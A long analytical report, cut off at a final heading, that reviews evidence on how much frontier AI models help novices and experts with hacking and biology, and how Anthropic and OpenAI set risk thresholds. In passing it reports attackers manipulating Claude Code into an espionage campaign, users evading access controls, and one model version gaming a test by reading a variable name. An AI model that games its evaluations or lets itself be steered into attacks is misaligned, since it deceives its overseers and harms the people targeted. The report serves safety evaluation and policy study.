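AISI commissioned the larger trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks with or without AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the two harder attacks.

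On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The trial was too small to show whether the novices' gain was real. If a fifth of novices succeeded without AI, reliably detecting an 18-point rise would take about 96 novices in each group, but the AI group had only about 78 people of all skill levels. Refusals may also have reduced the effect, since half of the AI users had at least one request refused.

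AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this early help gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. If so, it can also improve their chances of succeeding at later stages, which is another reason not to dismiss it.

The results were out of date within a month of their publication in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model act on its own. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour with simple instructions and little supervision, for less than $20 in total. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install the tool could now do the same. That is likely for these challenges, which had no active defenders, but they did not test it with novices.

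The second trial found a large effect among people who had some experience. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). They randomly gave one person in each pair an AI assistant, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone then had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network.

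| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for security flaws demonstrated | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | Not applicable |
| Reached the internal network | 65% | 15% | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The shares of people with and without AI who reached the internal network differed by 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of very roughly 24 to 76 points. Even the low end is a large effect, although someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

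Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI can get further together than either can alone. The evidence that AI needs the person is weak, because one failed run is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95 percent, and stronger models have broken into simulated networks without any help.

AI users were also much more likely to attack machines that were off limits. Of the 20 AI users, 15 did so at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 others. That is a serious failure for a professional tester, but it would matter little to a criminal, who isn't restricted to permitted targets.

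A hacking contest called NeuroGrid provides more data but a weaker comparison, because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI and those that chose it may have differed in other ways. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers results from 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports gains for experienced teams and worse outcomes for less skilled ones, the opposite of the pattern that Aguirre and colleagues tentatively found. The best AI-assisted teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, compared with up to 1.4 times overall.

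Beyond these, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice using AI for almost a year and compares that person's results with those of 29 past competitors. No published trial appears to have tested people using the strongest models of late 2026 against a network with active defenders, the situation that matters most for estimating *P* in a real attack.

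### What records of misuse show

Trials don't measure how many people will try to misuse a model. The main public evidence on this is AI companies' reports about the users they catch.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already broken into. The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

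The share may have risen because attackers became more dangerous, as Anthropic believes. It could also have risen without any change in the attackers, either because the company became better at noticing serious cases or because it analyzed only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail.

The best-known case is a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into targets around the world. Claude carried out most of the work, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. This is strong evidence that attackers can automate much of a real operation, which tests on simulated networks cannot establish, but it is weaker evidence about how much harm AI added. A state can hire skilled hackers, so without AI the same group might have attacked the same targets more slowly, or fewer of them.

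Attackers also don't necessarily use models' most advanced abilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) writes that criminals choose whatever is cheap and easy, and that he has seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. Attacks on old flaws still work well enough. If he is right, a model's skill at finding new flaws may add little to ordinary crime at first, then add much more if defenders fix the old ones. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

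### Five cases in biology

A September report by Anthropic (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says all five involved scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons development. Most uplift trials have studied novices instead.

Nobody has shown that any of the five was working on a weapon. Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Some of the scientists had hidden their identity or location to get access to Claude. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, told Gounder that this could be a sign of a secret program, or that the scientists could simply have wanted to use the best tools available.

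Anthropic draws a similarly limited conclusion. Bettelheim and Owens report that it takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, not as evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude is making worse. This is directly relevant to release conditions, because limits on who may use a model do little to reduce the harm from people who routinely get past them.

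In a separate 30-day search, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science. Counting them all as misuse would greatly overstate the problem, while counting only proven weapons projects would give zero.

### Why known cases don't reveal the total

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for misuse in a year. If those are half of the accounts that misused its models, the total is 2,000, and if they are 2 percent, the total is 50,000. The number of bans can also rise while misuse is falling, if the company gets better at detection.

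Some misuse never appears in any company's records. When Claude refused to help one of the five groups in biology, the group took its request to another AI model, and Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they do with it.

The published cases aren't a representative sample either. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Only one involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This may be because those models' safeguards worked, because fewer attackers had access to them, or because Anthropic missed the misuse.

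Even a complete list of misuse cases would not show how much harm AI had added, because it would have no comparison group to indicate what the same people would have done without AI. Randomized trials have a comparison group, but their participants are volunteers attacking practice networks. When a company stops an operation early, it also does not find out whether the operation would have succeeded, so better safeguards leave it with less evidence of how much harm its models could do.

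## Do published results support the companies' threshold decisions?

The published results give stronger support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is dangerously good at hacking than to any company's claim that its newest model is still below a biological threshold. Companies explain their tests much more fully than they explain how they use the scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

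### Acting before the answer is known

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 of its policy at the time. It had designed the protections at this level for models that could help people make known biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections because, after trials of written plans, virology tasks and probing by experts, it could not rule out that the model needed them.

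Under a rule of this kind, the company still decides how much doubt is enough. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which came out with Opus 4, was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that Anthropic didn't explain how it knew. A model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be unsafe. The trial of written plans couldn't establish that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold either. Opus 4 users scored only about 1.5 times as high as Sonnet 4 users, and the trial may well have been too small to distinguish the two models.

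OpenAI used a similar rule when it treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology. OpenAI compared the model's scores on four tests with cut-offs and counted refusals as successes.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
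| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because of the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both, which would leave one test passed and one failed. OpenAI does not say how many tests a model must pass to be rated High. The number hardly matters for a precautionary rating, since a single strong result can create enough doubt, but it would matter a great deal if OpenAI used the same tests to show that a model was below High.

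Once a company has rated a model as a precaution, it tends to give later models the same rating. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes its lower biological threshold, but that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as passing. The card's summary states more firmly that Anthropic judges the model to have the ability described by the threshold. The comparison supports that judgment only if the earlier models really had the ability, which Anthropic had assumed as a precaution. These ratings therefore justify keeping the protections, but they aren't evidence that any of the models would significantly help a novice.

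### How Anthropic decided that a model was below its higher threshold

In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether the model passed the lower of its two biological thresholds. It also acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of the higher one.

At the time, the higher threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. A model that makes scientists generally more productive arguably meets that definition. Anthropic replied that it had meant much greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and tested for that instead.

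The main test was a panel of more than a dozen experts, who rated the model's help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist). Anthropic had two rules for interpreting the ratings:

- A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal that the model had reached the lower threshold.
- A rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three, would be a meaningful signal that it might have reached the higher one.

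The median was exactly 2. Two biology experts gave the model a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

By these rules, Mythos Preview showed the sign of the lower threshold but fell far short of the sign of the higher one. The second result is unlikely to be due to which experts happened to be chosen. If none of 13 experts gives a 4, the share of similar experts who would give one is probably at most about 21 percent, well below a third.

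The rules themselves are harder to defend. Anthropic doesn't explain why a third is the right share. The threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the panel included only two chemistry experts. Even if both had considered a model world-class, it would have needed a top rating from a biologist to reach the required three.

Anthropic also used a sequence design task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which had tested 57 people at the leading edge of the field on it. Mythos Preview's average score beat at least three-quarters of them but did not beat the best person. Anthropic had set those two levels for comparison in advance, and it treats the task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences. The people had two to three hours. The model had a million tokens, far fewer than in AISI's hacking tests, so a higher limit might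 have raised its score.

Anthropic relied mainly on experts' opinions that the model was weak at original ideas and at telling good plans from bad ones. The protocols that biologists wrote with the model's help support those opinions, since all of them contained fatal errors. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but someone with the same evidence and a broader idea of "significant help" could have reached the opposite one. Anthropic says its judgments of what models can do are becoming more subjective, and that late in testing it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

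On May 26, Anthropic (2026) changed the definition, as it had said in April it probably would. A model now reaches the higher threshold only if it can substitute for scarce experts. Claude Mythos 5 came out two weeks later. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors without safeguards in place.

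That description comes close to the April wording of the threshold, though it leaves out how destructive the weapons would be. The new wording is more precise about the danger Anthropic has in mind, which was a good reason to adopt it, but the change makes the two decisions hard to compare. Mythos 5 could have been much closer to the old threshold than Mythos Preview was, and the published answer would still have been "not crossed."

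### How OpenAI reached its Critical cyber rating

In 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra to stating that the model had reached it. Benchmarks contributed to the decision, but OpenAI names no benchmark score that would make a model Critical. Instead, it applied the definition of Critical directly by having Astra attack real software in a laboratory.

OpenAI gave Astra source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating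 system, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took up to 12 hours to turn a flaw it had found into full control of the machine.

This evidence is much more direct than anything in biology, because the model did what the threshold describes. Contamination cannot explain the result either, since nobody had published the flaws. Irregular's outside tests support this result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

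OpenAI still had to judge whether the evidence met its definition. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's own experts reported successes on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results cover more systems but include no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention. A strict reader could object that people noticed the browser's missing protections and sent Astra back to complete the work. OpenAI's summary of the finding uses slightly looser wording, "without a person guiding each step".

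These objections are about whether Astra met every word of the definition in September, and they give little reason to doubt that it was extremely capable. AISI's Zero Energy results, published three months later, also support the definition's second condition, which concerns complete attacks. If OpenAI was wrong about "many", the mistake led to stronger safeguards a little early.

### Two similar models under different rules

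Four months before the Astra decision, two models with similar hacking ability fell under very different rules. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones slightly more often than GPT-5.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, so it could not release the model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Anthropic nevertheless applied the tighter restrictions. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, it restricted access because of the model's cyber abilities, not because its policy required it. *Section 3* of the same summary says Anthropic offered access only to vetted partners, through a defensive program called Project Glasswing, and monitored their use with automated classifiers.

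In June, Anthropic released a similarly capable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed certain risky cyber and biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The September version, Fable 5.1, still blocks many cyber requests, but Anthropic lets everyone use it to look for flaws in source code.

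Without a threshold, these models still had protections, but at Anthropic's discretion. If Anthropic offered its best hacking model without filters, it would not have to change its policy or explain why a threshold no longer applied. OpenAI could also weaken its rules, but outsiders could compare the new text with the old.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no cyber category, and its August Risk Report does not list hacking as a core threat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to count as a core threat, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. He is right that the omission is odd, since hacking ability was Anthropic's main reason for holding back Mythos Preview.

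### Do the newest reports answer the 2025 criticism?

Stein-Perlman complained more broadly in 2025 that companies published strong test results and then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth, yet OpenAI placed it just below High. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. The companies' tests also tended to show less than their models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model.

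One reader replied that very high bars are reasonable because benchmarks are such weak evidence of how useful a model is in real life. That may be true, and it is a reason for companies to state their bars and defend them. Stein-Perlman asked companies to do this and to say what would change their minds.

The newest system cards partly meet that request. OpenAI now gives a cut-off for each of its biology tests and explains where it came from. Anthropic lists its results next to the results it would consider notable. Both companies describe failures in their own tests. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some unfinished versions of Astra had used a variable's name to work out how many answers were correct.

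Neither company has published a rule for combining the results. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's notable level on two long virology tasks and on VCT, but fell far short of it on a test of evading DNA order screening. Anthropic concludes that the model "may" cross the lower threshold. Readers can't tell which other combinations of results would have led it to conclude "does" or "does not."

The criticism also matters less for some decisions now, because both companies treat their best models as having the abilities they failed to rule out in 2025. It still applies where they claim that a model is below a threshold. Astra missed all four of OpenAI's cut-offs for the biological Critical level, but on the closest one it scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. It would have met a cut-off 12 percent lower, and OpenAI describes the figure as preliminary. Astra's predecessor scored 0.529, which is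 some reassurance that the ability wasn't rising quickly.

In July, Anthropic assessed that Claude Opus 5 posed no more biological risk than Mythos 5, and concluded that it too was below the higher threshold. This reasoning is sound only to the extent that the judgment about Mythos 5 is, and all the doubt in that "much less clear" judgment also applies to Opus 5.

### Can precaution or secrecy excuse a thin explanation?

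Anthropic argues that once a model has the necessary protections, whether it crossed the threshold matters less, so the company can explain its finding in less detail. This argument is good when applied to the lower biological threshold, because if Mythos 5.1 will have the same filters whether or not it crosses, more months of testing would do little for public safety.

However, the argument relies on the safeguards instead of the tests, so outsiders need evidence that the safeguards work. It also doesn't help much with the higher threshold. Anthropic has applied extra restrictions on advanced biology to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without finding that either crossed that threshold, but a model above it may need more than those restrictions.

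Precautionary safeguards also restrict legitimate use. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber filters block some harmless work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users, including people defending their own systems, more at launch than it ultimately intended. Users who lose access to a useful tool because a company "cannot rule out" a danger have a legitimate interest in the company investigating whether that danger exists.

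The second justification for limited disclosure is that a full account could help attackers. OpenAI withholds the names of the software GPT-6.2 Astra broke into because some of it may still be vulnerable. It also keeps its detailed biological scenarios private. Two pandemic experts who tested Astra for new threats kept their findings confidential too. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that publishing those findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights.

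That is a good reason to withhold the content of dangerous answers, but not the number of experts, the spread of their ratings, the cut-offs or the rule for combining them. Knowing that a third of a panel has to give a rating of 4 doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic published that rule without any obvious harm, and the rule is the main reason outsiders can argue about the company's decision.

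### What outsiders can check

In the 2025 review of model reports described earlier, no company met much more than half of the applicable criteria for any biology test. The criteria came from STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what developers should disclose, such as how they built and graded a test, how they ran the model, and how the result affected their conclusion. Readers can apply it using only the published report. But STREAM covers benchmarks, and the hardest decisions now depend on panels of experts, so a company could document its benchmarks perfectly without explaining the evidence that decided the matter.

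Checking the results requires access to the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra before its release and reported results that readers can compare with OpenAI's. Both depended on OpenAI for access, and the system card gives OpenAI's summary of their findings.

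Government institutes are more independent, but they too need time and cooperation. When AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, it had too little time to finish the tests in which the model acts through tools. OpenAI reports that up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from AISI's long simulated cyberattacks. AISI listed these limits, which helps, but readers may not be able to tell from a three-line summary whether a test was rushed or thorough.

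The public knows much less about testing by the US government. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test Astra. The biology and cyber assessments in the September system card include results from SecureBio and Irregular, but none from a US agency. Axios reported that Anthropic said it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, but didn't say what officials tested or concluded. CAISI has published its results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but gave the scores of the leading American models only as a group. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether American officials agree with any of the ratings discussed here.

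Anthropic has created a way to have its conclusions checked without publishing all the evidence. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The reviewers could examine sensitive evidence and tell the public whether it supports the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report and thinks it should request one next time.

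Some developers publish no results for outsiders to check. In its 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biology or cyber tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### Would intermediate warning levels help?

The highest biological thresholds describe a complete result, such as a team designing and deploying a new weapon, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish. Even honest companies will therefore tend to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed. They can always point to a step that the model does badly or that nobody has tested, and they would have to reach the opposite conclusion without a full demonstration.

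A 2026 proposal would keep these thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would concern one bottleneck and have a trigger that a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves in a trial or how often people have to correct it. The company would name in advance the extra protections required at each level.

Google DeepMind already uses something like a warning level, which it calls an "alert threshold." The Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the one for cyber in 2025 without reaching the full threshold. Anthropic's extra biology restrictions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had a similar effect, but Anthropic decided on them after seeing what the models could do. With a warning level, the company would have promised the restrictions beforehand, and outsiders could have checked whether it kept the promise.

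The main difficulty is that the measurements are noisy. Suppose a warning level required more protections once biologists working with a model averaged fewer than four critical failures per protocol. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. If individual results typically varied by 1.5, the 95 percent interval would run from about 3.3 to 5.3, so the trial could not show whether the model had reached the warning level. The company would need either a much larger trial or a rule for uncertain results, such as applying the protections unless the whole interval is above four. Such a rule is cautious and avoids the need for a larger trial, but small trials would often trigger the protections.

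Adding levels also requires experts to choose more cut-offs with little evidence, and places more restrictions on scientists whose work is harmless. A company that knows exactly which measurement triggers a burdensome response has a reason to choose a test that is unlikely to trigger it.

These drawbacks are a reason to have a few levels, tied to steps that specialists agree are difficult, with modest protections at each. Companies are already adding safeguards in the gray area below their thresholds. Under the proposal, they would still have to use judgment, but mostly before seeing the results, when it is harder to choose a rule that gives the answer they want.

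## What research would close the gaps?

Researchers have proposed or begun work on all the main gaps in the evidence, but little of it had produced results by December 2026.

| Gap | Missing measurement | Proposed study | Who is doing it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores may not predict what people can do in a laboratory | How people perform with models that have different scores | A laboratory trial about every six months | Active Site plans to repeat its 2025 trial | No repeat published, and no regular schedule |
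| Nobody knows how much AI helps experts at the bench | Trained biologists' results with and without AI | Laboratory trials with experts | Anthropic supports longer studies of laboratory skill, but has not said they will include experts | None published |
| Biology scores don't translate into an estimate of risk | The chance of success at each stage, with a stated baseline | Shared threat models and expert estimates | A group led by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, for the EU | Under contract; no shared estimates published |
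| Most simulated networks have no active defenders, and some give the model a foothold | Success against defenders who respond, and success at getting in | Ranges with AI defenders, and ranges that include the break-in | Two research groups, separately | First results published, for models older than GPT-6 Astra |
| Testers allow different amounts of computing | Scores across a range of budgets | Common reporting | AISI and an international working group | Recommended, but no common standard |
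| Nobody outside the companies knows how well protections work | How often filters and customer checks fail | Independent audits | FAR.AI, AISI and the EU group | Some outside tests, but no full audit published |

### A laboratory trial every six months

A senior author on Active Site's trial, writing for METR, proposes running a large laboratory trial about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would still use benchmarks to test each new model, and the trials would show whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

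Companies can't run such a trial for every release, because they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's participants needed eight weeks, and four new frontier models appeared in that time. A similar trial that began the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would have ended on October 29, leaving researchers less than three weeks to analyze the results before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

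Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. The METR essay compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Testers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but the essay points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which makes the yearly costs closer than they look.

Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would need about 640 people in total. At Active Site's average of roughly $12,400 per participant, it would cost about $8 million, though the actual cost would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

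Skilled staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting the 153 participants. Later trials should be quicker to set up, but someone will still have to teach novices to use each new generation of models and search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. According to the essay, the main shortage is of people who are excellent at running operations, and funders should build permanent teams.

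Companies could pool money to pay for these teams, or government institutes could run the trials. Pooling has a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio are jointly funding a large laboratory study of non-experts, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

Even with good teams, checking a benchmark this way would take years. Five trials at six-month intervals would span two years, and five results could confirm only a very strong correlation with benchmark scores. According to the essay, adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. That helps keep a trial up to date, but if participants can switch between models, the trial can't show whether the higher-scoring ones help more.

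Pooling results could help with the small numbers of participants. Together, four trials of Active Site's size would have about 305 people in each group, close to the 320 needed to detect a doubling. But the pooled result would be an average over models released up to a year and a half apart. The essay also suggests that when companies need constant evidence, they could use a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people as new models appear.

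### Releases that nobody can reverse

Under this proposal, a company will sometimes release a model before a trial shows that it needs stronger protections. The METR essay argues that this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards.

That reasoning fails for open-weight models, which developers can't recall. Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights of Kimi K3 was 11 days after it launched the model, too soon for an eight-week trial. According to the essay, the proposal also fails if the possible harm between trials is too great or the next trial is too far away. Even with a closed model, tightening the filters doesn't change what users have already learned.

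Trials of closed models could give some warning about the open-weight models that follow. But if open-weight models lag closed ones in biology by about as much as the 4 to 7 months that AISI found in hacking, the warning could easily come too late. A closed model that just missed one trial would not be tested until the next, almost six months later, and the results would come at least two months after that.

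### Trials with experts

Testing for the higher biological thresholds requires trials with experts instead of novices. Work on cybersecurity has neglected experts too. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that company policies generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though they may be able to do the most harm. Zorz notes that AISI's Zero Energy tests also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

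Recruitment is the most obvious obstacle, since trained biologists are scarcer than students and have less time to spare. The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If AI raised experts' success rate from 50 to 70 percent, a trial would need about 90 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the threshold concerns teams, the trial would need about 90 teams in each group, or 540 people in total for teams of three.

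Very large effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 20 to 80 percent would take only about 13 teams in each group. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. That would be a very large effect, so a fairly small trial could be informative, though it could not rule out more modest help.

Scoring is harder than in a trial with novices like Active Site's, where researchers could check whether participants had completed established procedures. New research has no answer key, and researchers cannot ethically let a team build a weapon to see whether its design works. Harmless laboratory work is the best test of practical skill because the outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion, but researchers would still have to argue that it requires the same skills as the dangerous work. They could add simulations or written plans for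 the stages that they cannot safely carry out. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had specialists grade each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

Ethical oversight would also have to be stricter. Active Site needed approval from an ethics board even though its tasks were harmless. In a trial about dangerous research, experts might leave with new knowledge, and the researchers might be unable to publish their most important findings. The METR essay describes these problems as solvable but calls for pilot studies to begin now, because the methods will need several rounds of improvement.

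### Shared estimates of biological risk

A European project could help produce the shared expert estimates that biology lacks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces a contract to supply the European Commission's AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and frontier model assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The members include SaferAI, the research organization GovAI and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights, according to SecureBio (2026), which will develop the biological tests. SaferAI has already worked on expert estimates for cyberattacks, and several Nemesys researchers co-authored the paper on Amazon's trial of written plans. *From Discovery to Deployment* describes a year of work that will include testing whether proposed safeguards reduce the risks.

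*Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the budget for this part of the EU tender at about €1.8 million, roughly the cost of one trial like Active Site's. The project is therefore unlikely to include a large laboratory trial on top of its other deliverables.

Expert estimates would be more credible if the experts had a record of accurate predictions. Researchers can't check estimates of catastrophic risk, but they can check a forecast of how many novices will grow healthy cells in eight weeks. The METR essay recommends recording predictions before each trial. If researchers did this twice a year, they would gradually learn which experts are good at judging individual stages of an attack. That would not prove these experts can judge the risk of a whole attack, but it would be better than having no record.

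A second project concerns the tests themselves. In August 2026, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a plan for a working group on biological evaluations. NTI says the group, which it convened with the Chinese AI safety organization Concordia AI, includes experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US. They will examine whether tests measure the intended abilities, whether scores are consistent across graders and repeated runs, and how contamination and saturation affect results. They will not exchange biological guidance or advice on troubleshooting particular models. That rule makes it easier for rival countries to cooperate, but the group will have to judge some tests without sharing the details that make them dangerous.

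The UK has far more money for a related purpose. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announces up to £300 million for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defenses against biological threats. Only £100 million of this is public money. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) explains that the AI companies involved are contributing credits and access to their models instead of cash. Those contributions could be useful for threshold research, but the lab's stated purpose is defense, so it may not run any uplift trials.

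### Networks that fight back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) added AI defenders to several simulated networks. The defenders watched for intrusions, strengthened the machines and responded while an AI attacker was at work. The table gives results for the most effective defense in the two smaller tests and for the frontier-model defender in the other two.

| Network | Attacker's result without defenders | With AI defenders |
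|---|---|---|
| Test network with 6 machines | Captured every target | Captured none |
| Test network with 30 machines | Captured every target | Captured none |
| Simulated military intelligence network | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Simulated company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer, and advanced a third as fast |

These results show that leaving out defenders can greatly exaggerate an attacker's chances, but not that defenders would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The attacks on the two test networks lasted at most an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. One of the defensive strategies also gave a single AI full control over every machine, which many companies would hesitate to allow.

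Detecting an attack quickly also doesn't guarantee stopping it. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model did, but it made critical mistakes, including locking itself out. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay useful longer than ordinary ones, because better models will improve both the attack and the defense. This would solve saturation but make the scores harder to interpret. If an attacker succeeds 30 percent of the time this year and next, both sides may have improved, and the newer attacker could be much more dangerous to a company without an AI defender. Testers would need to report results with and without defenders, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do.

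Few ranges test how well a model can break into a network from outside, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tests this fully. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers both attacks on websites and movement through internal networks. Models completed a substantial share of the tasks, but they missed hidden entry points, struggled with long attacks once inside, and set off warnings when defenses were present. Their results also varied widely from run to run. The work dates from June, so the newest models might do much better.

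More realistic tests are also riskier to run. After AISI's models acted against real people and organizations, several of its teams worked with the NCSC on new security controls before AISI resumed most of its testing. Such work takes up skilled staff who could otherwise build new ranges.

The EU is also paying for work on cyber risk. The part of the safety tender that covers cyberattacks has a budget of about €2 million, according to the LessWrong post. In November, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a program led by the consulting firm Capgemini could result in mandatory technical audits before highly capable models are deployed in the EU. If it does, developers would have to give auditors the access that most outside testers now have to negotiate.

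### Reporting how much computing a test used

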